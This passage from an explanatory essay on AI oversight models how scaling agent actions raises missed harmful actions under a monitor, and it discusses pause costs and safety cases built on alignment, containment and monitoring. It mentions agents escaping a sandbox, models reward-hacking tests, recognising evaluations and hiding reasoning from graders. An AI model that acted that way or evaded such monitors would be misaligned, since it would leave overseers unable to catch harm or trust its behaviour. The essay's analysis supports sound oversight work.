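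These objections show that a single number shouldn't decide whether oversight is adequate. They still allow a comparison that shows which parts are uncertain, and the following calculation is an attempt at one.

### What happens when agents take more actions

Suppose agents take a million actions a month and one in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor examines 99.9% of actions and catches 80% of the harmful ones it examines. The number missed is

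actions × share that is harmful × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × (1 − 0.999 × 0.80) ≈ 2

If the agents take eight times as many actions and nothing else changes, there are 80 harmful actions and the monitor misses about 16. To keep the number missed at two, the company has to catch 78 of the 80, or 97.5%.

Examining the last 0.1% of actions would hardly help, because a monitor that examined every action and caught 80% of the harmful ones would still miss 16. The catch rate has to rise to about 97.6%, which means the monitor can miss only about one in 42 of the harmful actions it examines, down from one in five.

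The example assumes eightfold growth, but large increases can happen quickly. Agents' running time in OpenAI's research organisation rose from less than one agent-workday per human workday before June to 3.1 by mid-August. If actions tripled along with running time, the company in the example would have to catch about 93% of harmful actions to still miss only two.

The people who investigate alerts would also have more work, because at the same false alarm rate, eight times as many actions produce about eight times as many false alarms. A developer can buy more computing power for its monitors, but finding and training eight times as many expert reviewers would take much longer.

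The sum gives every harmful action the same weight. If 15 of the 16 missed actions deleted a temporary file and one deleted a customer database, the total would be a poor measure of the damage. More capable agents with greater reach could also do more harm per action, so the damage might grow faster than the number of missed actions.

It also counts a late catch as a success. If half of the 64 caught actions have already done their damage, those 32 and the 16 missed actions bring the number of harmful actions to 48. The company should therefore count only catches that leave someone time to intervene. For example, Business Today reports that in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have left time to intervene.

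Finally, the share of harmful actions may change. With eight times as many actions, the old monitor would miss two harmful ones if that share fell to one-eighth of its earlier level, and about 32 if it doubled. The catch rate could also change, particularly if the new model left less evidence in its reasoning.

### The costs of slowing down

Delay makes people wait longer for useful products and research, including research that could make AI safer. A company that waits alone may also lose its lead to a less careful competitor. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at "a real competitive cost". Stricter oversight has drawbacks even without a pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run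 the models it covers, and that tighter security has delayed research.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on the severity of the harm it prevents. Suppose waiting a month to improve a monitor costs £2 million in lost benefits and reduces the number of missed harmful actions that month from 16 to 2. The delay pays for itself if the 14 prevented actions would have cost more than about £143,000 each on average. Clerical errors are unlikely to cost that much, but it is quite plausible that break-ins at other companies would. The better monitor would also keep preventing harm after that month.

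Restricting one model may set a developer back less than it seems, because the model's computing power can go to other work. After OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra in August, the processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models' gains offset about 85% of that reduction. According to OpenAI, allocation to those other models rose 17.2%, which implies that the total across all the training workloads it analysed fell by only about 2%. This shift is beneficial if the other models are safer or researchers use them for safety work. But if they are nearly as capable, the restriction moves some of the risk to them.

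Companies can also restrict an agent's access before resorting to a general slowdown. A bank whose monitor fell behind could stop its agent from opening overdrafts above £100 but let it continue its other work. Shared standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, since rivals would have to wait too. Some developers have waited even without such standards. Anthropic, for example, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

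So the fourth premise is reasonable if "a reason" does not mean a decisive reason. A gap in oversight matters more when people cannot undo the harm, and a delay can at least end once the monitor improves.

### Safety cases as a decision rule

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. In a safety case, measurements of oversight directly inform the decision to deploy, because the developer has to show how its evidence supports the claim that the system is safe enough.

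OpenAI proposed guidelines of this kind on 29 September 2026, built around alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main recommendations:

- For alignment, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit a test, and block progress if models recognise tests too often. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide things there.
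- For containment, partly trained models should attack the sandboxes and every service they could touch, to expose gaps.
- For monitoring, developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and run a live monitor that can alert a person and pause a run before it causes harm.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because unexpected behaviour can emerge at each new level of capability. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

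The growth sum shows how such a case might work. Suppose a company wants its agents to take eight million actions a month, with at most two harmful actions going uncaught. Each part of the case needs its own evidence and a response if that evidence falls short.

| Claim | Evidence | Response if the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will take at most eight million actions a month | Usage records and an enforced cap | Lower the cap |
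| At most one action in 100,000 is harmful | A random sample of real actions, checked by outsiders | Keep the agents in a sandbox |
| The company catches 97.5% of harmful actions | Planted attacks that resemble real work | Stay at one million actions if the catch rate is still 80% |
| Staff can stop a harmful run before serious damage occurs | Unannounced staged incidents | Remove tools that can cause irreversible damage |

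A capability threshold alone might require a pause once a model's METR time horizon passed a certain length, but a company could carry on if nobody could measure the horizon reliably. In a safety case, missing evidence counts against going ahead. Safety cases are therefore better suited to oversight, where so many figures are missing, but they are also slower and more expensive.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it usually wants to proceed. The company might choose planted attacks that its monitor handles well, or miss a danger nobody has thought of. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on shared norms for red-teaming safety cases (looking for weaknesses in them) before they first use a model. Outside evaluators could do some of this red-teaming if they had enough access.

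Pachocki would combine safety cases with shared capability limits. Developers would agree not to pass the first limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He expects AI to help with this work but doubts that monitoring will improve as fast as initial training could. OpenAI has since said that the test for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability.

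The proposal sets no first limit or date, and it does not specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Amodei has called for a law requiring risk assessments and independent testing. Such a law could settle who verifies the results, but regulators would still have to decide how many and what kinds of missed harmful actions are acceptable.
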